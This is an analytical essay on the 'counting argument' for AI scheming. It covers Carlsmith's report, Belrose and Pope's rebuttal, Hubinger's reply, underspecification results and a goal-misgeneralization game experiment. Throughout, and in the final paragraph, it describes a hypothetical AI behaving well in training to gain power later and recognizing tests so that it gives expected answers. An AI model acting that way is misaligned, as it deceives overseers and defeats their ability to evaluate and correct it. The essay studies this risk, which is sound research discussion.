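Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI could behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which they call scheming. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines whether ordinary training might produce such a system. A schemer and a system that has the intended goal could get equally high rewards, so the reward alone wouldn't select between them.

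According to the strict counting argument, more possible schemers than non-schemers would earn high rewards in training. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve all of them. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming and still earn high rewards, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason to think that training avoids them. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

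Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts something false. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training set is

19,999 to the power (100,000,000 − 992)

If every solution that fits the training data were equally likely, the network would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but networks trained on this task do generalize. Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data and generalize badly, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain the result. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for mistakes on held-out images. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy and at most 53% test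 accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5% test accuracy on the same task.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor one. The result depends on what counts as a possibility. In the toy machine, the principle gives the first-bit rule a probability of 6% if the possibilities are functions and 53% if they are combinations of settings.

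This is a decisive objection to any argument that counts functions or goals and treats them as equally likely. Several participants in the later discussion agreed that the strict version is weak for this reason.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that the comparison with overfitting should count the ways of implementing each function, such as programs or weight settings, rather than the functions themselves. By that count, a simple rule can have more implementations than all its rivals combined, as it did in the toy machine. Deep learning's success is then consistent with the counting argument, and the question becomes whether schemers or non-schemers have more implementations.

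A calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a program has 100 bits, and any bits that it doesn't need can take any value. A program that isn't scheming needs 40 bits of general machinery and 20 bits to specify the one intended goal. That leaves 40 free bits, so there are 2⁴⁰ versions of it. A schemer needs 10 more bits of machinery, to work out when it should behave well, but any of 2²⁰ goals will do. Each of those goals leaves 30 free bits, so there are

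2²⁰ × 2³⁰ = 2⁵⁰

versions, about a thousand times as many. If the extra machinery takes 30 bits instead of 10, there are only 2³⁰ versions, about a thousand times fewer than for the program that isn't scheming. Schemers are more numerous only if the freedom to choose a goal is worth more bits than the extra machinery costs. Hubinger's point therefore rescues the form of the argument, but the conclusion now rests on two quantities that nobody knows how to measure in a real network.

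Belrose and Pope dispute both of them. They expect training to disfavor the extra machinery, because a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested, while networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. They also reject the idea of a separate part that holds the goal. They see a goal as a way of describing patterns in a system's behavior, and they argue that training a whole network for its task is generally more efficient than building an all-purpose planner that could serve any goal. If they are right, there is no separate part that could be filled in 2²⁰ ways. The underlying problem remains, though, because patterns of behavior that look the same in training can still differ elsewhere.

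They answer the hazy version by saying that people once made an equally hazy argument that networks would overfit, and experience proved it wrong. One objection in the discussion is that this experience came after decades of work on preventing overfitting, whereas nobody has done the same work for scheming. The objection is only partly right, because Zhang and colleagues' Inception network generalized well even without explicit regularization. But the architecture and starting weights also came from earlier trial and error, and in Peleg and Hein's experiment a poor choice of starting weights lowered performance by about 13 points.

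A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, describes the general form of these arguments: there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X. This inference holds only if there is no strong reason to expect a Y. For overfitting, researchers had such a reason because they could use test sets to check thousands of times which solution training had found. The strength of the comparison with scheming depends on what tests are available for scheming.

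### Rules that agree on the test set

A held-out test set exposes a pure lookup table, but it can't distinguish between two rules that agree on every input its source produces. Suppose the source produces only the eight four-bit strings whose first two bits are equal. A network trains on six of them, and its developers hold out 0011 and 1100. The lookup table with default 0 gets 1100 wrong, so the test exposes it. But "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit" both get all eight strings right. The two rules disagree on the other eight four-bit strings, such as 0100, which the source never produces.

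More data from the same source wouldn't help. If the network's design and starting weights treat all four bits alike, volume wouldn't help either, because the two rules would have exactly the same volume. Such a network should learn to copy the wrong bit as often as the right one, or to use some mixture of the two.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same procedure and data, changing only random choices such as the starting weights. The models did almost equally well on ordinary test sets but varied much more on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or retinal scans from a camera type missing from the training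 data. They found the same problem in language processing and in predictions from health records.

The networks in these experiments had the same design, training data and optimizer, so whatever preference these create for good solutions wasn't enough to determine how a model would behave on the stress tests. Good test accuracy is strong evidence against the prediction that networks will only memorize, but much weaker evidence that a network has learned the intended rule when another rule would do equally well on the test.

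An experiment by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on the worry about goals. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. Tests on new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed this.

Belrose and Pope cite evidence on the other side from John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance very well across many tasks and architectures, even when the test data look fairly different. The two findings are compatible, because average accuracy can carry over predictably to new data while models still differ on particular kinds of input. How much these differences matter depends on whether those inputs are rare oddities or situations where mistakes do the most harm.

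D'Amour and colleagues' models and the game-playing agent had learned something that happened to match the intended behavior in training. They were not scheming, so a suitable test was enough to reveal the difference. In the four-bit example, a developer can find out which bit the network copies by testing it on 0100. A scheming network would be harder to catch, because it could recognize the unusual string as a test and give the expected answer.
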